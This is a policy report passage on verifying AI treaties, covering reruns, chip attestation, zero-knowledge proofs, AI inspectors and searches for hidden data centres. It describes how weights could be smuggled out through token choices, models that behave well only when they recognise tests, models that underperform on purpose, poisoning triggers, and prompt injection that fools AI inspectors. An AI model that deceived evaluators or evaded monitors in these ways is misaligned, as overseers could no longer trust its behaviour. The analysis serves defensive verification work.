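Inspectors can avoid this compromise if they can reproduce the original computation exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several open models on rented Nvidia chips with standard software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when he kept the chip type, software, number format, batch size and the way the model was split among chips the same. Runs on chips of the same type from two cloud companies also matched. The only exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added partial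 results in whatever order they arrived. Switching to different software fixed this for one of them.

Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running, so the developer only has to log the batch size at each step. Earlier software that made the results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own version. An exact rerun doesn't require the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, and once on a full pass through the model. The program is a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed.

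Exact rounding can also expose hidden work. If a developer adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch size changes, which often changes the rounding in the declared answers. But in Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when a model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. In those cases, an extra request could leave no trace in the rounding.

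*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of the models that search systems use to turn text into lists of numbers, found a similar pattern. Repeated runs with one common software library gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed them by about 10^-7 at one level of precision and 10^-4 at a lower one. With a compressed number format in another library, other inputs in the same batch changed the results by up to 0.03.

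### What could leave the site unrecorded

Sampling can find false records only if the monitor captures all the traffic. A developer that ran a forbidden model at a monitored site would still have to get the results out, and it could hide them in ordinary answers. When two tokens have almost the same score, the developer can choose between them to signal a 0 or a 1, and either choice would pass a rerun that allows for rounding differences.

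Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much information could escape in this way from models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the result for one of the largest was less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. That is about 0.1 bits per token, compared with roughly 17 without the check. On a site with 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens per second, it still adds up to

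200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits per second.

At that rate, a cheat could smuggle out a trillion-parameter model's two terabytes of weights in less than five days. This is a worst case, in which the site runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer, but it shows why exact reruns would be so valuable.

The gateway would close some other routes for leaking data. A sender could hide data in message fields that it can fill in freely, such as padding, or in the timing and order of messages. The gateway would overwrite the free fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and release messages on a fixed schedule. A developer could still fake hardware failures and use the point at which an answer breaks off as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day from 200,000 chips, and at that rate this method would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.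 That is far too slow to leak a model, but a developer could leak a page describing a new training method in about three weeks.

The developer could also bypass the monitored link by sending signals through radio waves, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks guards, filters and jamming could realistically keep such channels below a few thousand bits per second but not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending the same model would take about 500 years and sending the page would take 24 seconds.

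A monitor on the outside link also cannot directly detect forbidden work whose results stay inside. To find it, inspectors would have to check whether the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were busy. None of these checks would cover an undeclared cluster at another site.

### Who decides what a mismatch means

If a developer can't produce a record, or produces one that doesn't match its hash, Cankaya's design treats the check as failed. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have done undeclared work or lied about its settings, or there may have been a technical fault. If the closed computers disagree with one another, no answer comes out and the parties have to investigate.

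Honest errors limit how small a violation inspectors can recognise. If 0.1 per cent of honest reruns fail because of glitches, 3,000 checks will produce three mismatches on average, the same number as if the developer had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. If only one honest rerun in 100,000 fails, the chance of three or more accidental mismatches in 3,000 checks is about 1 in 200,000, so three mismatches would give inspectors good reason to suspect cheating.

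That calculation assumes glitches occur independently, but a software bug can affect many records at once. Karvonen and colleagues report that a bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Under a treaty, reruns might have flagged many of these answers, and Anthropic would have had to convince a foreign inspectorate that it had made a mistake.

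Cankaya proposes that the parties first test the system to learn which false alarms are common. They would also agree on an investigation procedure in which the developer discloses more at each stage until the parties can tell whether a mismatch came from error or malice. He regards the details as partly a political question and leaves open who would make the final decision. That is a serious gap, because an inspecting party that could prolong investigations at will could make the developer reveal more of its secrets, bypassing the protections in the rest of the design.

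The inspecting party could also create faults on purpose to leak the developer's secrets. Its computers in the closed environment handle those secrets in readable form, and one of them could report a wrong result. The computers would then disagree, and no answer would come out. An accomplice outside could read a missing answer as a 1 and a normal answer as a 0, so each check could leak one bit.

Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if it is exceeded, but even a low limit would let some information leak. If the parties tolerated three faults in 3,000 checks a day, a rigged computer could spoil any of about 4.5 billion combinations of three checks. The choice of combination could convey about 32 bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in eight days. Releasing a single verdict for the whole day's checks would reduce the leak to about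 one bit a day, but one genuine glitch could then deprive inspectors of the entire day's result.

### Which parts exist

The designs combine tested components with others that exist only on paper:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Copying and storing network traffic | Commercial products; the Deutsche Börse stock exchange uses 60 such devices in Frankfurt |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Researchers have built a version from a reprogrammed network switch |
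| Gateway that also hashes the traffic | Software simulation only |
| Reruns that tolerate small differences | Working software, tested on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters |
| Exact reruns on ordinary processors | Proof of concept on a model with 4 billion parameters |
| Closed computers that check one another | Design on paper |

The gateway simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, but the 100,000-chip site in the storage estimate would send out about 320 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close the gap, because existing network equipment already works at comparable speeds. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably evade network monitors and reruns until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems and test the results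 against determined attackers.

Methods for checking training runs are the least developed, although a cap on training compute would need them most. The rerun experiments by Karvonen's team and Cankaya tested models that were answering requests, not models in training. Even honest repetitions of a training run gradually diverge, and a check that tolerates the difference leaves room for forgery, as happened with proof of learning.

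Training is also harder to monitor. A developer can serve customers from separate groups of a few hundred chips, each with its own monitored link, but a large training run may connect chips across a whole data centre. Inspectors would have to treat the entire cluster as one closed unit or monitor its internal links, which carry far more data. Cankaya expects that monitors on those links could record only random samples of the traffic. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether passive splitters would work at the speeds of those links.

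## Chips that report, zero-knowledge proofs and AI inspectors

The closed computers that rerun a developer's records have to read everything, so both sides have to trust them completely. A treaty could rely on them less if the chips that did the original work signed a statement about it, or if the developer could prove its claims mathematically. An AI model could also read the secret material and report an agreed finding before being erased. All three methods give inspectors an answer without the underlying evidence, so inspectors need another reason to believe it.

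### How a chip signs a statement

Hardware attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip and that should never leave it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. A check could then go as follows:

1. The inspecting party sends a random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old statement.
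2. The chip starts a program in a protected area of memory and computes a hash of the program's code.
3. The program loads the model, hashes its weights and does the agreed work, such as running a test.
4. The chip signs the two hashes, the random number and the result.

Inspectors compare the first hash with the hash of a program both sides have approved, and the second with the hash of the model in service, without ever receiving the weights. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and Anthropic describes a version in which data are readable only inside servers that can be verified as trustworthy. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists confidential computing as one way for an auditor to check whether a running model is the one outsiders evaluated.

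It is also fast, because the chip does its ordinary work and adds a signature. But the commercial version protects a customer from a prying cloud operator or a thief. Under a treaty, the chip's owner would have the strongest motive to tamper with it, and could do so in a national laboratory.

Several academic teams showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server can defeat its protections. In *TEE.fail*, published that October, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They could then make AI work on Nvidia chips look protected when it was not. *Battering RAM* had reported a related attack on older memory with a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a product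 in a guarded data centre, but a signature from today's servers is weak evidence when the party being inspected controls the building.

The damage one stolen key can do depends on the rule. If inspectors accept a test result from a single server, one key is enough to forge it. If every chip has to report its own work under a compute cap, a developer would have to steal 10,000 keys to hide a run on 10,000 chips, unless it could get them from the manufacturer.

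### Adding a processor that enforces the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip. In an essay by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, this "guarantee processor" sits on the path that data take in and out of the AI chip, so inspectors would not have to trust the rest of the hardware. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and, if it detects tampering, wipes the secret keys and disables the AI chip.

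The second processor could add up the computation in a training run and sign the total. It could also enforce the cap by stopping a run that has no licence to continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can exchange data with.

IFP wants the design to be open and the rules to be updatable, because new attacks will appear and treaties change. But whoever can install new software on the guarantee processor can change what it reports. A treaty could require both sides to sign every update, but then either side could block an urgent repair. If the processor can disable chips, someone who gains control of it could also use it as a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

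The essay proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry would then develop into a product. These figures come from people promoting the idea, and the budget doesn't cover replacing or refitting millions of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

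### Why rivals distrust each other's chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A chip designed to report to foreign inspectors would be unlikely to ease Chinese officials' concerns.

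The United States would have the opposite worry about a Chinese chip. A manufacturer that creates the secret keys can keep copies, and a government that obtains them can put mathematically valid signatures on statements about work that no chip did.

Both sides can read a published design, but they still have to establish that the factory built the chip to that design. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to determine whether a scan of a finished chip matches the published design. Inspectors could destroy and scan a random sample, as with the identical measuring devices for warheads, but an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors to compare.

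The parties could instead require two signatures on each report, one from a processor built by the developer and one from a processor built by the inspecting party. If the developer's processor signed a false report, the report would still lack the second signature. But the inspecting party's processor needs access to the secret data to check it, so the developer still has to prevent that processor from leaking the data.

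### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof does not need trusted chips. It is a calculation by which a prover convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always produce one, and a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of passing with a false claim.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a method called sumcheck that underlies many proofs about AI models. Suppose a developer has committed to four hidden numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. The numbers are the values of

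f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check takes two rounds:

1. The developer adds up the terms over y and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 17, then picks a random x, say 4. The developer now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) equals g(4), which is 12.
2. The developer sends h(y) = f(4, y) = −1 + 14y. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 12 and picks a random y, say 3. The developer opens its commitment at the single point f(4, 3), and the checker confirms that this equals h(3), which is 41.

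A developer that claimed 18 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so when the checker picks from billions of numbers, the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. The developer then has to defend that value with more false messages until the final check exposes it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and language models consist largely of matrix products. The messages in this basic version still reveal some information (here, that the first two numbers add up to 8), so a zero-knowledge version has to mask them with random values.

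### What a proof about a reply establishes

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment to a model's weights. It can then prove, for each reply, that the committed model produced that reply from the given prompt. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

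One H100 running FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

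The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proofs for longer texts, of up to 16,384 tokens. Sable also covers the random choice of words and the point where the reply stops. FlashProve checks neither, so a developer could cut a reply short and still prove it. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would reveal secret weights. An inspectorate that asked for 3,000 a day would collect that many within a week.

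The table combines these results with figures that Xia and colleagues collected. The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

| System | Model | Proving time | Multiple of the ordinary computation | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.8 seconds per inference | No figure | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | No figure | Yes |
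| Sable | 30 billion, 3.3 billion used per token | 85 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 17 | No |
| Sable | 32 billion (Qwen2.5) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 50 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion used per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per fine-tuning step | About 1,000 | Yes |

The multiples depend heavily on the software used for comparison. Sable's 17 looks low because Solberg's own software generates text slowly with that model. The 50 becomes about 90 when compared with SGLang, a faster open-source program for running models. Across Sable's dense models and FlashProve, the time grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used for each token.

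Nobody would prove every reply at these prices, because a site with 100,000 chips would need about seven million more. With random sampling the cost is modest. One H100 running FlashProve could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in

3,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 27,900 seconds,

or less than eight hours. If a model used ten times as many parameters per token and the cost grew in proportion, four H100s could keep up with 3,000 requests a day.

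Other limits matter more for now. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, and many real conversations are much longer. Its proofs concern a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with this version, none matched at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. In Solberg's tests, such a version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8 per cent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. The loss is small, but a company competing for customers would notice it. Inspectors would benefit, because the developer could no longer hide messages in its choice between tokens that score almost the same.

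The checker also has to know the prompt and the reply. Inspectors might sample real traffic so that a dishonest service can't single out their prompts. If they do, somebody has to protect the customers' messages, perhaps by checking the proofs on a closed computer at the site. The computer could be ordinary and would never hold the weights, so it would be much less of a risk to the developer than a cluster that reruns the model.

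Infobae notes that FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. Inspectors would also have to trust the software. Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow checker in Lean with the same guarantee. The fast checker agreed with the slow one on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Help Net Security says someone still has to confirm by hand that the Lean statements mean what the paper claims. Rival states could each write their own checker from the published protocol, which they can't do with a chip.

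### A valid proof about a decoy

A proof shows that a reply came from the model the developer committed to, but the developer chooses that model. If it submits a harmless model, A, for testing and gives the defence ministry a dangerous one, B, it can commit to A and send inspectors thousands of valid proofs. Better mathematics would not reveal B, because every proof would still be about A.

The proofs help against this decoy when someone other than the developer chooses which replies to check. If a monitor on the network link has already hashed all outgoing traffic and inspectors pick replies at random, the developer can't prove that A wrote one of B's answers, except where the two models would have written the same text. To hide B, it would have to send B's answers by another route or run B at another site. A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is safe. If A behaves well only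 when it recognises a test, the developer can still produce valid proofs for the bad answers A gives in service.

### Proofs about training

Proving how a developer trained a model requires far more computing resources. VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, and the proof still takes about 1,000 times as long as the step. At that ratio, proving a 29-day training run on the same hardware would take about 79 years. Xia and colleagues also found that a 13-billion-parameter configuration did not fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with 80.

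*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't train on the test. The main operations, timed separately on texts of 512 tokens, took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A complete audit would take longer.

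Despite the title, this proves nothing about how much computation the training used or which data went into it, so it can't help inspectors check a compute cap. They could use it to check a limit on what a model can do, provided the model doesn't underperform on purpose.

The score itself can also leak secrets. Liang and colleagues propose measuring how well a model predicts a particular text, because an unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. A rival that could choose the texts might use its inspections to find out which documents a developer had collected, even though the proof would reveal only the score.

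### An AI model as the inspector

Proofs and attestations can only verify a precisely stated claim. Many rules are vaguer, such as a ban on a type of training method or a duty to keep adequate safeguards. Checking them takes judgement, but a human expert who reads the code will remember it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of having a mutually trusted AI system read the code instead, but says this would require favourable developments in AI technology.

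The two sides would first agree on a model, its instructions and the answers it may give, such as "compliant", "not compliant" and "unclear". They would load the model onto a sealed computer at the developer's site, where it would read the code and logs and output a single answer. The parties would then wipe the computer or destroy its memory, erasing everything the model had read.

An AI inspector has to be good enough to find a violation. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked an AI agent to find a hidden goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. A single investigation succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but the agent was looking for a single planted flaw that no government was trying to hide.

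One side may also have tampered with the inspector. A 2025 study by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more documents than the small ones. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, so the study doesn't show that anyone could plant a false verdict this way. Still, a state that had slipped documents into the inspector's training data could put the trigger in its own code, and reading the inspector's weights would probably not reveal the tampering.

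A developer doesn't need a planted trigger if it can mislead an honest inspector with comments, file names or log entries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against malicious instructions and similar manipulation. Because they adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded.

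A treaty would give the developer this advantage, because the developer won't admit an AI inspector that it hasn't examined. Once it has a copy, it can revise its records and test them in private until they pass. The parties could prepare a pool of inspectors and draw some at random after the developer has committed to its records. If a set of records fools 80 per cent of the pool, five inspectors drawn at random will all miss the violation about a third of the time. Random selection helps less if the inspectors are similar, because records that fool one will often fool the others.

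The third weakness is the answer. A choice among three words carries at most 1.6 bits. A written report of 300 tokens, from a vocabulary of 200,000, could carry up to

300 × log₂(200,000) ≈ 5,300 bits,

or about 660 bytes. A tampered inspector could smuggle out a page describing a training method in five such reports, although it would manage less if the text had to read naturally. Short answers prevent this, but a bare "not compliant" gives an honest developer nothing to rebut. The parties would then have to investigate, with the same risk of exposing secrets as after a failed rerun.

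### Choosing between them

| | Chip attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting party must trust | The chip's maker, its keys and its resistance to tampering | The mathematics and its own checking software | The model's judgement and the sealed computer |
| Inspected party must trust | That the chip has no backdoor | That the proof and its timing hide the weights | That the computer leaks nothing and the wipe is complete |
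| What leaks when it works | The result and which program ran | The result, the architecture and, in FlashProve, the prompt and reply | The finding |
| Decoys it can defeat | A substituted model or false log on attested chips | A substituted model, if inspectors choose the replies | Clumsily invented records and code that breaks the rules |
| Decoys it misses | Work on other chips; a model that recognises tests | Models outside the commitment; a model that recognises tests | Records written to fool it; anything it isn't shown |
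| Readiness | On sale, but unreliable against an owner who tampers | Prototypes for replies; far too slow for large training runs | An idea, with experiments on parts of it |

Zero-knowledge proofs look the most promising for enforcing a rule that only tested models may serve the public, because neither side has to trust the other's chips and sampling reduces the computation needed. Chip attestation is the only one of the three methods that could plausibly cover a large training run soon, so enforcing a compute cap would require better chips or closer guarding of the present ones. Rules that require judgement would need human inspectors until AI inspectors are much harder to fool.

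Combining the methods could also offset their weaknesses. A developer could run an agreed inspector model on its own computers and prove that the model answered "compliant" when given the committed code. The inspecting party would then not need a sealed computer, and the code would stay with the developer. The proof would have to hide the prompt, which FlashProve's does not, and handle far more than Sable's 16,384 tokens, since a large developer's code runs to millions. But the developer could still rehearse against the inspector and leave out the files that mattered.

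## Finding sites and models that were never declared

A proof can show which model wrote a reply, and a sealed computer can check the records it receives, but neither helps with a data centre that the developer never mentions. A state can leave out a great deal, as Syria did with its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had confirmed that Syria's entire declared stockpile had been destroyed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after that. In May 2026, after his fall, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that he had hidden from them. Syria had declared 26 sites, but according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, more than 100 others may have been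 involved with chemical weapons.

Better instruments at the 26 sites would not have revealed munitions stored somewhere else. Likewise, inspectors at a state's declared sites would see the same million chips whether or not the state had another 100,000 in a tunnel. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds, because without it inspectors monitor only the computing that a state chooses to show them.

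### What each method can find

The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Method | What it can reveal | Scale at which it works | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales accounts | Chips missing from declared sites | Any cluster larger than the accounting error | National stocks, and chip makers' output and customers |
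| Satellite images | Large buildings with unusual cooling | About 10,000 and above, if nobody disguises the site | Little that a rival couldn't already see |
| Power records | Large loads that stay steady day and night | About 10,000 and above, with many innocent matches | How busy factories and military sites are |
| Financial and purchasing data | Orders for chips, chillers and transformers | No known limit, but small orders attract less notice | Prices, suppliers and expansion plans |
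| Insiders and interviews | Any site, training run or model they know about | Depends on the number of people, not chips | Potentially everything the person knows |
| Challenge inspections | What a suspected building contains | Any size, once inspectors know where to look | Whatever the host cannot cover or remove |

### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of plants and follow them to declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years. If the count of new chips is reliable, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty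 begins.

Chips could also help confirm their own location. MIRI's *Summary* describes a check in which several servers exchange signals with a chip and measure the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the responding device is at most 300 kilometres away. But an owner who extracts the chip's secret key could copy the key to another machine, leave that machine in place to answer, and move the chip elsewhere.

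Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of these but still leave about a million unaccounted for.

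Suppose inspectors do much better than that. The table shows how quickly the missing chips could reach a cap of 10^26 operations if each is rated at 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that:

| Share of the 20.2 million missing | Missing chips | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,010,000 | 3 days |
| 1% | 202,000 | 14 days |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 143 days |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 3.9 years |

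An inventory that is 99 per cent accurate could therefore miss a cluster large enough to break the cap in two weeks. This is the worst case, because the missing chips may be broken or spread among thousands of small owners, and a cheating state would still have to collect, connect and power them.

Because chips do wear out, a country could also hide working ones by reporting them as failed. If a country with two million chips reports that 3 per cent fail each year, it writes off 60,000 a year. Unless inspectors watch the country destroy those chips, it could keep ones that still work, and 60,000 working chips would reach the cap in 48 days.

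A state can even hide chips at a declared site. Baker writes that it could leave chips in ordinary server rooms unreported, put them in secret rooms, or have staff move them during an inspection to areas the inspectors won't visit again. Inspectors could prevent such moves by sealing every hall before they start counting.

### Looking from outside

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers. These look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

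The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study included no disguised sites. An underground hall, or one inside a factory that already has cooling towers, would be much harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats sites above 100,000 as hard to hide.

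Power records are of limited use for finding undeclared sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The inspecting party needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a cheating government could falsify them or give the site its own generators.

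Purchasing data could help to tell a data centre from a paper mill. If a chip costs $30,000, the chips alone for a cluster of 10,000 cost $300 million. But the chips for a cluster of 1,000 would cost $30 million, which a large country could easily hide in its defence budget.

MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. Satellites would probably miss a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each, though the developer would have to connect the sites, lose some efficiency and involve more people. If each site had five accomplices, each with the same 2 per cent chance as before of talking, at least one would almost certainly talk. But technicians who think they are maintaining an ordinary cloud service would not know about the training run, so they could not report it.

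How much these blind spots matter depends on the cap. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips needs 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24, which 1,000 chips would reach in 29 days. This is presumably one reason the draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft describes it as a significant challenge to be justifiably confident that no party has a secret project.

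More efficient training methods would make even a high cap harder to enforce. Anson Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that pace, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about 27 months, and a hidden cluster of that size would be at the limit of what satellites can find.

Finished models are even harder to find. About 25 H100s have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion parameters, so a state that had secretly trained one, or kept an undeclared copy, could run it in a single room. That much hardware could serve only a limited number of users, but that might be enough for a team of hackers or weapons designers. Chip counts and satellites can make secret training difficult, but they do little to hinder the secret use of a finished model. Such use would probably be discovered only if someone who knew about it revealed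 it.

### Insiders and protected interviews

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three have precedents and need no new technology. A state can gather intelligence without its rival's consent, but it may have to reveal its sources to convince other governments.

Inspectors looking for hidden sites can ask much narrower questions than inspectors studying a training method. They could show an engineer the list of declared data centres and ask whether she has used, visited or heard of any others. Her answer would reveal almost nothing about algorithms, but it might reveal a secret unrelated to the treaty, such as a permitted military computer. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

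An employee who talks to inspectors needs protection from her employer and her government. If inspectors pick 40 employees at random every three months and interview each one alone for the same length of time, managers can't tell who said something important. But a harsh government could still punish all 40, or threaten their families. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people privately inside or outside the country, and to help them and their relatives leave. An AI treaty could copy that provision, although a major power might well refuse to let a rival take its best engineers abroad.

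### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA extended its search beyond declared sites in 1997, when it introduced the Additional Protocol. Its older system, designed mainly for declared facilities, had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Laura Rockwood, the protocol's principal author, told RFE/RL that it gives inspectors access to information and places across the whole fuel cycle, including the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors who know roughly how many centrifuges a country can make can ask where they all are, and a chip inventory would let them do the same for AI chips.

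Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped in February 2021. For the next four years inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants, but could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. But the IAEA says it can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities unless Iran applies the protocol again.

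Iran has since closed most of its declared sites as well. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran ended it in November. The IAEA counted 13 declared facilities that the June attacks had not damaged. But since Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, Iran has let inspectors visit only those at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

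Damage therefore explains only part of the refusal. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran says inspections can't resume until the United States lifts its military threat. Inspectors who confirmed what had survived the bombing, and where it was, could help an attacker choose targets. Iran may also want to conceal what it has done with the uranium. Either motive would lead Iran to refuse, so outsiders can't infer its motive from the refusal.

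Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the June 2025 war, but the plant has never been inspected. In September 2026 Western governments complained that the IAEA still did not know its precise location, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). An AI treaty should therefore require early disclosure of each site's coordinates and floor plans. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, instead of about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. If the same rule applied to data centres, inspectors could challenge an unreported one while it was still under construction.

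In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked for access, and Iran refused. The agency could tell from the images where to look, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October that observation from outside could not replace direct access, Shorouk News reported.

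An interruption is also hard to repair. Rockwood told RFE/RL that the IAEA has lost its "continuity of knowledge", meaning it no longer knows what Iran has and where. Matthew Sharp, a former White House official, gave the example that if Iran diluted its enriched uranium before inspectors measured it, they would struggle to establish how much Iran had started with, and so whether any remained.

### The inspection nobody has requested

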